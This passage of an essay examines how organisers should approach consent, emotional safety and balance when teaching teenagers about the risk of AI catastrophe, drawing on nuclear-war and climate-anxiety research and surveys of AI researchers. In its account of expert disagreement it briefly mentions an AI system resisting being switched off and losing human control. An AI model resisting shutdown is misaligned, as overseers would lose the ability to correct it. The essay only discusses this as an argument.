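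The usual title, "an introduction to AI safety", makes this worse because many parents will expect advice about passwords, fake images and cheating on homework. A parent who signs with that in mind has agreed to little more than her son's attendance.

No general rule in the laws above requires a signature before a teenager hears an alarming argument, and it would be a bad idea to invent one for every lesson on nuclear weapons or climate change. Organisers do have a moral duty to explain what the session involves, so that anyone who signs knows what they are agreeing to. A notice of a few lines is enough. It could explain that the speaker will argue that advanced AI might kill everyone or escape human control, that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that pupils can leave at any point without giving a reason. If the organisers also hope to recruit, the notice should mention that.

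### A 14-year-old in a public Discord server

Anyone can set up a community, called a server, on the chat service Discord. Many campaign groups and video channels have one, and a 14-year-old can join without anyone there learning her age. Discord's terms have set a minimum age of 13 in most countries, and the company must get a parent's authorisation for her account if her country's data law requires it. The volunteers who run the server don't normally need a parent's permission for her to read what anyone can read. A determined 14-year-old can also claim to be 19, so requiring permission would achieve little.

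Organisers can still plan for a minor's presence. Imperial's questions for organisers include whether under-18s might turn up at something meant for adults, and whether an online platform is safe for them. On a public server, the answer to the first question is nearly always yes. The welcome page should tell newcomers who runs the server, what the group campaigns for, that members discuss human extinction, and where to go if the discussion upsets them. It should also say that organisers don't hold private conversations with minors, and organisers should follow that rule.

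If a volunteer learns that a member of the server is 14 and wants her to do more than read, such as join a video call, help with a campaign or come to a meeting, a parent should agree first and know which adults will be there. She should agree too, after hearing what the work involves and that nobody will mind if she stops. Most of this goes further than the law requires. The reason for it is that neither her parents nor a teacher can see what happens on the server.

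### A 16-year-old at a school talk

A school decides whether to invite a speaker and is responsible for the pupils during the talk. Parents don't usually sign a consent form for each visitor. The evidence on reasoning supports trusting a 16-year-old with the material, at least in an ordinary lesson with her usual teacher present. Her own agreement needs more attention, because pupils can't freely leave a talk held in class time. She should know the subject beforehand and be able to skip the talk without explaining herself in front of her friends.

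The speaker should give the school an honest description early enough for it to reach parents. A notice with a chance to opt out is probably enough. For their experiment, Defoe and colleagues sent parents an information letter and a form to return if they objected, and pupils could refuse for themselves. Of about 810 pupils at eight schools, just under 10% did not take part, including those who were ill or absent that day. Requiring every parent to return a consent form would exclude pupils whose parents had no objection but forgot to send it back.

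Passing round a sign-up sheet at the end of the talk goes beyond the lesson the school agreed to. Neither the school nor the parents agreed to let an outside group contact the pupils afterwards. It is better to leave a web address with the teacher, so that a pupil who is still interested that evening can look it up away from the speaker and other pupils.

### A 17-year-old at a residential camp

A residential camp needs both a parent's consent and the teenager's assent, even if she is mature and a few weeks from turning 18. The organisers take over her daily care and may have to make medical decisions, arrange her travel or send her home. The research also gives least reason for confidence in a 17-year-old's judgement when feelings are strong, friends are new and leaving is difficult, and a camp combines these conditions. A parent's consent is still needed if the camp puts no pressure on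 her.

The parent should know the topics, the organisers' names, the sleeping arrangements, who has passed background checks, and the rules on contact between staff and students. The parent should also know who pays for the camp and whether the funder hopes to recruit future staff there. The student should get the same information, written for someone her age. She also needs to know that she can ring home whenever she likes and leave early without losing a scholarship or a reference.

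A parent's consent to a camp covers only what the parent has been told about. The camp director's permission could not have been enough for the proposed trip from ESPR to Burning Man. The parents had agreed to a supervised summer camp, so they would have had to separately approve a student leaving it with one of the adults, even if the student wanted to go.

### A 17-year-old first-year at a university club

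Some students start university at 17, when the law in most places still treats them as minors. It would be odd, though, to require a parent's signature before they can attend a weekly discussion, since they have already chosen a degree and may be living away from home. Their own agreement is enough for talks and an introductory fellowship, if the university's rules allow it. Whether they are 17 or 18, they should know what the fellowship covers, that it gives no credit, and whether the organisers will be looking for people to recruit.

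The university's safeguarding rules still apply to a student under 18, and a club may not realise that it has one among its members. Taken literally, Imperial's rule would require an assessment for any society activity that includes her. Its advice to avoid one-to-one situations would also conflict with the individual conversations that groups like Georgia Tech's depend on. A club that relies on such conversations should ask on its sign-up form whether a member is under 18, and hold them in a café or a shared common room. For an overnight retreat, it should get a parent's consent or ask her to wait until she turns 18.

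Her 18-year-old neighbour has reached the legal age and can go on the retreat without asking anybody, but the two students otherwise differ little. Gardner and Steinberg's findings on undergraduates suggest that both would decide better alone. The organisers can easily send the details a week ahead and let every first-year, whatever her age, reply from her own room.

### When a parent says no

A parent's veto can harm a teenager by denying her access to an argument about her own future. Some parents will refuse because the subject sounds like science fiction, because they dislike their child's new interests, or because they refuse most requests. Article 13 of the Convention gives the teenager a claim to information whether or not her parents find it sensible. Confident pupils with educated parents can also get consent more easily than others. A pupil who has left home, or whose parents control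 her closely, may have nobody she can safely ask.

A common reply is that organisers can require both parental consent and the young person's assent. This protects a son who doesn't want to attend the camp, but it also lets a father keep out a daughter who does. Defenders of the rule should admit that it will sometimes exclude teenagers who would have benefited.

Requiring agreement from both the parent and the teenager has a much smaller downside if organisers do so only where an adult takes responsibility for the teenager or asks something of her. A father can refuse to let his daughter spend a week at a camp, but he has a much weaker claim to stop her reading a public syllabus, watching a lecture or asking her physics teacher what he thinks. An organiser who has to turn her away from the camp can still point her to the reading list. He shouldn't keep the contact secret from her father,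 since safeguarding rules exist to prevent secrecy between adults and minors. If she is estranged from her family or afraid of them, a volunteer should not decide alone that her parents' permission is unnecessary. The organiser should bring in a school counsellor or a social worker, who may be able to find out who can give permission.

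## Does hearing that AI could kill everyone harm young people?

No published study appears to have followed young people after a talk on AI catastrophe to see how they felt, slept or coped in the following weeks. Research on two older threats, nuclear war and climate change, is fairly reassuring about the average listener but much less informative about the few who are already anxious or depressed. A visiting speaker rarely knows who they are.

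### What surveys have asked about AI

Young Americans have become gloomier about AI, largely because they worry about their job prospects and what AI is doing to their ability to think. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. According to WPXI's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence*, 42% felt anxious, 18% felt hopeful, and 31% felt angry, up nine points from a year earlier.

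Other polls show much the same. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents, and Pew later noted that even some teenagers worried about job losses. In its June 2026 survey of adults, 73% of those under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Tynes reported in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* that 55% of under-30s in the same survey felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021.

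The questions behind these figures didn't mention extinction. A seventeen-year-old might tell Gallup that AI makes her anxious because she expects a chatbot to take her first job, or because she lies awake thinking that everyone will die. An earlier poll of 1,017 American teenagers aged 13 to 18 came a little closer to measuring the second kind of fear. TIME's *What Teenagers Really Think About AI* reported that they wanted lawmakers to treat the risks of AI as a top priority, but they could want that without being frightened.

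Pollsters have mainly asked the general public about human extinction. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That figure would include anyone thinking of nuclear weapons. Neither result shows how often people think about extinction or whether doing so upsets them.

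*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reported that 96% of 300 participants had a fear of death in the context of rapid AI progress. This figure may be misleading because of how the study's statements were worded. One was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", which many people would have agreed with long before ChatGPT existed.

Psychiatrists have begun to distinguish fear of an AI catastrophe from worry about jobs. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for clinicians, puts this fear in a separate category and suggests that media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen it. The reviewers expect the fear to be worse in people who find uncertainty hard to bear or tend to assume the worst. Their prediction is plausible, but they base it on reasoning about anxiety in general, not on an experiment with warnings about AI.

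### How frightened were children of nuclear war?

Two American psychiatrists, William Beardslee and John Mack, tried to answer a similar question during the Cold War. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave questionnaires about nuclear matters to 1,143 students, most of them adolescents, in three cities. The majority were concerned about at least some part of the nuclear threat, and some were afraid. One student wrote that it had shown "how stupid some adults can be". Most of the students had learned about the threat from the media or at school, not from their parents.

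In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) acknowledged that he and Mack had not sampled schools systematically. They had also asked only about nuclear matters, so the students could tell what interested the researchers, and the researchers could not compare nuclear war with the students' other worries.

Later researchers fixed some of these problems, and their results depended heavily on how they asked the question. When Offer and colleagues asked 356 Chicago pupils a general question about the problems facing the world, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. Goldenring and Doctor gave 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 a list of 20 worries, and 58% said they worried about nuclear war, which ranked third after a parent's death and bad grades. Because it ranked below bad grades, I would not make too much of this fear, but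 it was clearly more than a product of the questionnaires. Bachman's national surveys asked more than 16,000 final-year pupils the same question each year, and the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982.

More than a third of the 1982 pupils agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be mankind's fate within their lifetimes. Most of them also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again, so teenagers can apparently expect a catastrophe without losing hope.

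In the Californian study, the pupils who worried most about nuclear war scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, talked to their parents about it more, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In a Toronto survey of over a thousand students, more fearful students thought more about their own futures and felt more able to influence politics, while those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness.

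These findings don't show that frightening teenagers is good for them, because confident children with talkative parents may find it easier to think about an awful subject. The Toronto study also found that 8% of participants felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and they tended to be younger and poorer than the rest. Beardslee noted that no study had shown the nuclear threat causing serious psychological illness, but also that no large study had tested for this.

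### The dispute over nuclear lessons

None of this research tested the effects of teaching young people about nuclear war, which some teachers did in ways that seem reckless now. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) described a class in Chicago that discussed where to put the morgue, and one in Massachusetts where two dozen final-year pupils held hands and looked into each other's eyes while imagining that the other person would die in a nuclear war.

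The best-known teaching unit was *Choices*, which the National Education Association, America's largest teachers' union, published in 1983 for pupils of about 13. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, wrote its ten lessons. Most of the details here come from Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, which is hostile to the unit but quotes it at length. In the first lesson, pupils looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud and heard descriptions of Hiroshima. They then listed their feelings in small groups, and one pupil from each group read the list to the class. In later lessons they studied radiation sickness and could draw circles on a map of their own city to show what a bomb would do at each distance. The unit advised teachers to admit their own fears to make it easier for pupils to do the same.

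Supporters of teaching children about nuclear war thought that children were already frightened and that adults were leaving them to face that fear alone. In September 1983, an 11-year-old from Iowa told a congressional committee, "I want a future, too", according to Mirga (1983), in *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears*. Republicans on the committee had strongly objected to the children's testimony. Tony Wagner was president of Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group that produced its own lessons. He called the lessons civics for the 1980s in the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985).

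Joseph Adelson, a psychologist, and Chester Finn, an education scholar, attacked this kind of teaching in *Terrorizing Children* (1985). According to a later summary in *Commentary*, they argued that amateurs in survey research had produced most of the studies of children's nuclear fears, and that even the professionals had mixed poor methods with politics. The criticism of methods is fair for Beardslee and Mack's first study, and Beardslee more or less accepted it. It is hard to apply to Bachman, who drew a national sample from about 130 schools a year and asked about many other topics too.

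Commentary added a more interesting worry, that the lessons might produce the fear they claimed to treat. Fear passes easily from adults to children, so anyone who wants to teach frightened children should first have good evidence that they are frightened. That demand is reasonable, and it applies to a speaker who justifies a talk on AI by saying that teenagers are already terrified. But the critics had not measured the effect of the lessons either. A polemic called *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism* printed letters from 10- to 12-year-olds whose teachers had made them read a novel about nuclear war. One child wrote, "I pray I am lucky and die." That letter is horrible to read and a good argument against setting the book for children of that age, although the letters printed were presumably the worst ones.

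Some of the doubts are more persuasive because they came from campaigners themselves. Sanford Gottlieb, of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War, warned in 1985 that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation were leaving many students more depressed and powerless.

Someone speaking about AI can avoid the worst of this fairly easily, because pupils can follow the argument about systems with the wrong aims without picturing how their families would die. If the talk doesn't work without such a picture, the speaker has reason to improve the explanation.

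### Does worrying about the climate make people ill?

Climate researchers have more recent data and have made more progress on the question of cause. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that about 60% were very or extremely worried about climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of pressures on young people's mental health and sleep, recounts that 75% of respondents found the future frightening and 45% said that worry about the climate harmed their daily functioning.

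Hickman and colleagues surveyed each person once and did not vary what anyone heard, so these figures do not prove that alarming messages harm young people, although they are often cited as proof. Someone who is already anxious will probably worry about the climate along with everything else. Someone who has been through a flood may be distressed by the flood itself, and unhappy people may look for gloomy news. Each of these would produce a link between worry and poor mental health even if no message had made anyone worse.

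The scoping review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (2026) reports that in a British survey of 539 people aged 16 to 24, those with a current mental health diagnosis or treatment were more distressed about the climate. So were those who took part in activism, and those who had gained a sense of purpose from it. The survey can't show which came first in any of these cases. The same limit applies to newer work, such as *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a survey of young Australians.

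*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) used a long-running British study that has tracked the same people since before birth. Participants reported how concerned they were about climate change when they were about 30, and completed standard questionnaires on well-being, anxiety and depression one to two years later. Concern about the climate made almost no difference to later mental health once the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, personality, income, parents' depression and anxiety, and other factors.

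This is the best evidence so far that worrying about a global threat doesn't, on average, make people ill, but it has serious gaps. The participants were twice the age of a Leaf student. The question was about concern, not panic or sleeplessness, and 88% of those who answered felt some concern. Only about 420 of the 5,146 people had complete data, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They would also probably have missed an effect smaller than about a point and a half on a 30-point depression scale.

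Studies elsewhere are less reassuring. In New Zealand, people who were more concerned about climate change became somewhat more distressed over the following year. Major-Smith and colleagues note that researchers found a small link between climate worry and anxiety across 11 European countries, but little link with depression or poor sleep, and hardly any sign of harm in the United Kingdom.

Even these studies begin with people who are already worried, and none tested whether a lesson or talk caused the worry. An hour with a persuasive speaker who expects the world to end could affect a listener more than years of background news, or the listener could forget it within days. The climate research doesn't show which is more likely.

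### Fear persuades, but that is a different question

Health campaigners have run many experiments on frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. The studies compared people who received a frightening message, for example about smoking or a disease, with people who received a milder one or none. A message counted as successful if it moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction it recommended.

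Frightening messages did work, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person in the frightened group moved further than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they told listeners how to avoid the danger. They were also more effective when they recommended a single action, such as getting a test, rather than a lasting change of habits. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

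In these studies, backfiring meant that people became less persuaded, so this last result doesn't justify making a message as frightening as possible. Someone who accepted the message, did as it recommended and slept badly for a month counted as a success. This doesn't matter much in health campaigns, because a frightened smoker who quits will probably live longer, which is worth a few bad nights. Persuading people in these campaigns also benefits them, because the recommended action protects the person who takes it.

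Nothing a teenager does this year will noticeably change her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a speaker should not pretend otherwise. She can still learn about the risk, argue about it with her parents, write to a politician or join a campaign. These are worthwhile, and enough people doing them might change policy.

*Choices* dealt with this problem by telling pupils a story about monkeys on a Japanese island. One by one, the monkeys learned to wash sweet potatoes. When the hundredth learned, the knowledge supposedly spread to almost all the others by mental contact. "You may be the 'Hundredth Monkey'", the pupils read. The mental contact was made up. Telling a room of sixteen-year-olds that one of them may be the person who saves the world would be nearly as dishonest, though that claim is hard to disprove.

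It is also unclear whether having something to do makes people feel better. Major-Smith and colleagues found little evidence that taking more personal action on the climate protected people from any effects of worry. In Finland, young people who felt confident that they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no chance of change. Some researchers have found that the link between climate anxiety and poor mental health is weaker among people who act with others, perhaps because they have company.

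Organisers who want recruits have a conflict of interest. The standard advice for making a frightening message kinder is to offer listeners something they can do, but this also makes the message more persuasive. If the only action a speaker offers is joining their programme, the message becomes an effective recruiting tool. To be fair to listeners, the speaker could suggest actions that don't benefit the organisers. The speaker could also say that adults, especially those building these systems, are responsible for the problem, and that listeners don't have to do anything about it.

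### Rare cases of serious harm

Averages can hide serious harm to a small number of people. The usual example is the Zizians, a group some of whose members had moved in rationalist circles. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the group was linked to six deaths in three American states, and prosecutors have charged several people associated with it. The AP described young computer scientists who had met online and wrote about radical veganism, gender identity and AI.

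Citing these deaths as an effect of the catastrophe argument would be wrong. AI was one of several preoccupations in an isolated group, and nobody has shown that it led to any of the killings. The belief that AI could destroy humanity is also too common to explain them. Most Americans now hold it, if the Politico poll is right, and almost none of them will hurt anyone.

Public records are an even poorer guide to the causes of suicide and self-harm. An inquest in England must establish how someone died, but it doesn't have to weigh every reason the person was unhappy. A note or diary that mentions AI would show that the person was thinking about it, but illness, bereavement or loneliness might have mattered much more.

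Organisers therefore shouldn't treat belief in the argument as a warning sign. They should watch for a listener who stops eating or sleeping, cuts off family and friends, sees no point in living, or starts to think violence would be justified. If someone talks about suicide or hurting others, the organiser should pause the discussion of AI, stay with that person, and bring in the school's safeguarding lead, or the emergency services if the danger is immediate. Arguing that superintelligence is probably further off than the person thinks doesn't help.

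### Running a session

No one has tested any of the usual precautions at a talk on AI catastrophe, but researchers have tested content warnings in other settings. Bridgland and colleagues (2023) combined experiments on these warnings and found that people who received one were about as upset by the material as people who did not. People who were warned were also more anxious while they waited for the material, and the warnings didn't generally lead them to avoid it. So a notice sent home before a talk probably won't make the talk less upsetting, but it is still worth sending for the sake of consent.

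The case for careful pacing rests on clinical judgement. Beardslee thought that young people are frightened by partial accounts, which may turn them away, and that they need a relationship in which they can ask questions over time. A speaker with an hour should therefore raise extinction well before the end, leaving time for the reasons to doubt it and for what people are doing to prevent it. At a camp, the subject should be raised in the morning, because students who hear about it last thing at night will next talk to other tired, frightened teenagers.

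Setting aside **time for questions** has a precedent from 1983, when ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Education Week (1983) reported that Educators for Social Responsibility gave teachers questions to ask in class the next day, including how pupils had reacted and felt and whether they thought the film was realistic. The question about realism is the most useful for an AI talk because it invites pupils to doubt what they have just heard.

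Speakers shouldn't make pupils report their feelings to the room, as *Choices* did. The closest evidence comes from trials of single debriefing sessions for people who had just been through a trauma. Rose and colleagues (2002) reviewed these trials and found that the sessions didn't prevent post-traumatic stress. In one trial, people who had been debriefed were worse off a year later. A talk is much less serious than a trauma, but the finding is a reason to let pupils write down questions anonymously and not to press quiet pupils to speak.

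Before the talk begins, everyone should know the name of an adult they can speak to afterwards. In the Californian nuclear study, 51% of pupils had never talked to their parents about nuclear war, so organisers can't assume that the conversation will happen at home. At a school, this adult should be a teacher the pupils already know, and at a university, a tutor or someone from student support. It should not be the person who hopes to recruit them, because a frightened student is grateful to whoever calms her down and may find it harder to refuse that person's next invitation.

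The visiting speaker usually leaves before anyone knows how the talk went, so follow-up falls to the school or club. A few days later, a teacher can ask the class whether they are still thinking about anything from the talk, and can look out for pupils who seem withdrawn. Schools could also use the follow-up to fill the gap in the research. A school with several classes could randomly choose which hear the talk this month and which hear it next term. All the pupils would answer the same short questions on mood, sleep and worries beforehand, a week after the first talks, and again a month later. The questions should list AI among many other possible worries, to avoid prompting pupils to name it. The school should tell pupils and parents about the study, let anyone decline, and have someone ready to help any pupil whose answers are alarming.

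## How should a speaker present the disagreement among experts?

A speaker with an hour has to explain which questions about AI catastrophe experts disagree on, and by how much, to an audience that mostly can't check her claims. She can mislead them by presenting a contested forecast as a finding, or by setting a serious worry beside a flat denial and letting them assume that experts are evenly split. Teachers have faced the same problem with religion, war and the climate for decades, and they have rules that a visiting speaker could borrow.

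### Rules from the classroom

In West Germany, people long suspected civics teachers of slipping their own politics into lessons. In 1976 a state agency for civic education held a conference in Beutelsbach to discuss the problem. According to Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, the participants didn't agree on what civics was for, but the conference produced principles for teaching it that German teachers now generally accept. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, put a question mark in the title of his summary because he meant it only as a proposal.

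*Der Beutelsbacher Konsens im Wortlaut* (Wehling, 1977) sets out three principles for teachers. A teacher may not catch pupils off guard, by any means, to give them the opinions she wants them to have. Whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also be presented as controversial in class. Pupils should learn to work out where their own interests lie in a political situation and how they might influence it. Wehling also asked whether a teacher should make a special effort to bring out views that pupils wouldn't meet through their own background.

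The ban on overwhelming pupils rules out some popular openings for a talk on whether AI could cause human extinction, such as the claim that most of the class won't live to be thirty, made before pupils have heard any reason to believe or doubt it. The demand for controversy rules out a talk that contains only the catastrophe argument. Under the principle about pupils' own interests, which is the easiest to forget, pupils should learn how to press a politician for tighter or looser rules on AI, depending on whether they accept the argument.

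Reinhardt, who taught civics, worked out when a teacher needs to step in. If a class is already divided, she only has to moderate, or enforce rules if the argument turns nasty. If everyone agrees, she has to introduce other views. If nobody cares, she may have to provoke the class with a forceful opinion and explain afterwards what she was doing. Members of a student AI safety society usually agree with each other, since few sceptics sign up for eight weeks of reading about a danger they don't believe in. The discussion leader has to raise the doubts, and asking "does anyone disagree?" probably won't be enough.

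In England, section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in lessons. Section 407 requires the same people to take reasonable steps to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come up at school or in activities the school organises. Similar duties apply to private schools.

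The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains the legal meaning of "partisan" using a 2007 court case. A father had challenged the government's decision to send schools *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. The judge thought the best synonym for "partisan" was "one-sided", and he allowed schools to show the film alongside guidance for teachers. The case is probably the closest precedent for a teacher who wants to show a class an alarming film about AI.

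The Department for Education says schools can teach climate science as fact and don't need to present deniers' claims for balance. Teachers shouldn't promote a view on what to do about climate change, though, because that may be a political issue. A demand that governments pause AI development is plainly political. The extinction claim is harder to classify because it is a claim about facts, but the science isn't settled. The department advises schools to give a balanced factual account of doubtful cases without promoting any view.

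The department asks for a "fair and dispassionate" approach and prefers two significantly different views to several that differ only slightly. A speaker who contrasts one colleague who expects catastrophe in five years with another who expects it in twenty therefore gives pupils little balance. Balance in this sense doesn't require equal time or an opposing view for every opinion.

The school is responsible for what a visitor tells its pupils. It should review the slides beforehand and keep a teacher in the room, and if the talk turns out one-sided, the teacher can correct the imbalance in a later lesson. Campaigners may express partisan views to pupils who are old enough to understand that other people dispute them. But an outside organisation may never try to engage pupils in political activity, so a PauseAI volunteer could argue for a pause but couldn't pass round a petition.

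When the guidance came out, some people warned that it could confuse schools and put them off certain subjects, as Whittaker reported in *Political impartiality guidance*. A cautious head could easily decide against a talk on human extinction, which would leave pupils with whatever they found on YouTube. *Political impartiality in schools* also doesn't cover 16 to 19 academies, further education colleges or universities, so many English 17-year-olds and every first-year student fall outside it.

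The philosopher Michael Hand offers a test that works in any institution. Under his "epistemic criterion", a teacher should treat a question as open only if the evidence allows reasonable people to hold contrary views. Where the evidence settles the question, she should teach the answer, even if much of the public rejects it. Hand first defended the test in 2008, and in *Revisited* (2025) he surveyed the objections to it and replied to one.

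Whether a teacher can present the claim that AI could cause human extinction as true under Hand's test depends on what "could" means. If it means that nobody can rule extinction out, a teacher can present the claim as true, along with the fact that some leading researchers take it seriously. If it means that there is a substantial chance of extinction, the question is open, so a teacher who dismisses the claim breaks Hand's rule just as much as one who teaches it as fact.

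Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, rejects two of Hand's main arguments but keeps the test for what he calls momentous propositions, those where a false belief has serious consequences. In such cases he thinks it is immoral, not just bad teaching, to let students go on believing something false. Few propositions are more momentous than the end of humanity, but high stakes don't justify presenting an open question as a known fact. A speaker who takes Tillson's argument seriously has to be especially careful to describe the state of the evidence correctly.

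Tillson also makes a practical objection to Hand's way of distinguishing teachers by whether they intend to persuade. Two teachers with different intentions might behave in exactly the same way. One test Tillson considers is which answers a teacher would mark as wrong. This works fairly well for an introductory fellowship. If a student finishes the reading and says she still doesn't expect a catastrophe, the leader can treat that as a conclusion or as a misunderstanding to clear up.

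### What the experts disagree about

"Experts disagree" covers several separate arguments, and people who are alarmed about one may be relaxed about another.

A few scholars think that nobody will ever build the systems in question. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that, for mathematical reasons, computers can't match human intelligence. Most AI researchers don't go that far. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

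The date is much less certain than it looks. In a similar survey a year earlier, it was 13 years later. The 2023 survey also asked researchers when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance only by 2116. That is almost 70 years after the first date, although the two questions are nearly the same. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Many people at AI companies expect far faster change. Anyone choosing a degree has reason to care who is right, so pupils should see the range of dates, not just the one the speaker favours.

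Experts also disagree about whether such systems would be dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that these systems would kill everyone. Yann LeCun thinks that machines will eventually be more intelligent than people, but that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He thinks humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals. The usual reply to LeCun is that an AI system could resist being switched off without wishing to dominate.

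LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both seriously worried. This is a helpful fact to give a class because it shows that people who understand the technology are on both sides. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition, in January 2025, reported that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly.

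Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare the warnings to a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit land on its head, decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. But they propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes catastrophe seriously alongside other problems. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker's examples of present harms include discrimination by algorithms, AI-generated child sexual abuse, exploited workers in poorer countries and the loss of creative jobs.

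Jecker and colleagues also object to letting technology leaders run the ethical debate, since these leaders profit from AI and have an interest in what the public worries about. Pupils should hear this objection, and they can also ask what others in the debate stand to gain. People who play down the danger may work for AI companies too, and campaign groups raise money more easily when donors are frightened.

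Much of the paper criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. That criticism doesn't apply to the catastrophe argument as most speakers present it, because the catastrophe they describe would kill everyone in the room. The claim that catastrophic risks distract people from immediate harms is more relevant, and other researchers have tested it. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Those who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about them but no less concerned about immediate harms. That is fairly good evidence that people can worry about both. But a speaker who spends an hour-long lesson entirely on extinction has no time to discuss harms such as fake nude images, which a sixteen-year-old may already have seen of a classmate.

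### What the surveys can tell a class

Speakers like to settle these arguments with a survey figure, but the figure depends heavily on who answered. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of several groups later polled on that exact sentence. About 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of people waiting to hear Soares talk about his book in March 2026. Opinion may have shifted between the dates, but people who choose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are not a representative sample.

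AI researchers aren't a neutral sample. They know how the systems work, but they have no special training in forecasting, and people who thought AI would destroy the world might have chosen another career. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, took steps to reduce and measure bias, but no survey can fully correct for the missing opinions of people who didn't reply.

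The wording of a question also affects experts' estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that researchers received four versions of a question about extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the broader and narrower versions, and perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents were making up a number on the spot.

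Researchers at University College London got a very different impression when they let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk wasn't among the top ten concerns, and only 3% were most worried about it. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. A speaker who quotes only one of the surveys will mislead the audience.

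The gap between forecasters and the heads of AI companies puzzles people even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

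The forecasters and Amodei were answering different questions. The forecasters had a precise definition of extinction and a deadline. Amodei gave no date and was talking about things going really badly for humanity, which could happen without extinction. A median also removes extreme opinions, which journalists tend to seek out. Amodei sees AI systems before the public does, which is a reason to listen to him, but he also has a company to promote and rules to lobby for. The forecasters had fewer conflicts of interest, but they made their estimates before ChatGPT came out, and skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

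### One result, three true sentences

AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, and a speaker preparing slides now should use its figures. The 2023 survey is still good to practise on because its headline result has caused so much confusion. One version of the question behind that result asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Across the versions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

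All of this can be true at once. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. The median, halfway along the list, is 5%. The mean is about 16% because the two highest answers raise it. Four of the ten gave at least 10%.

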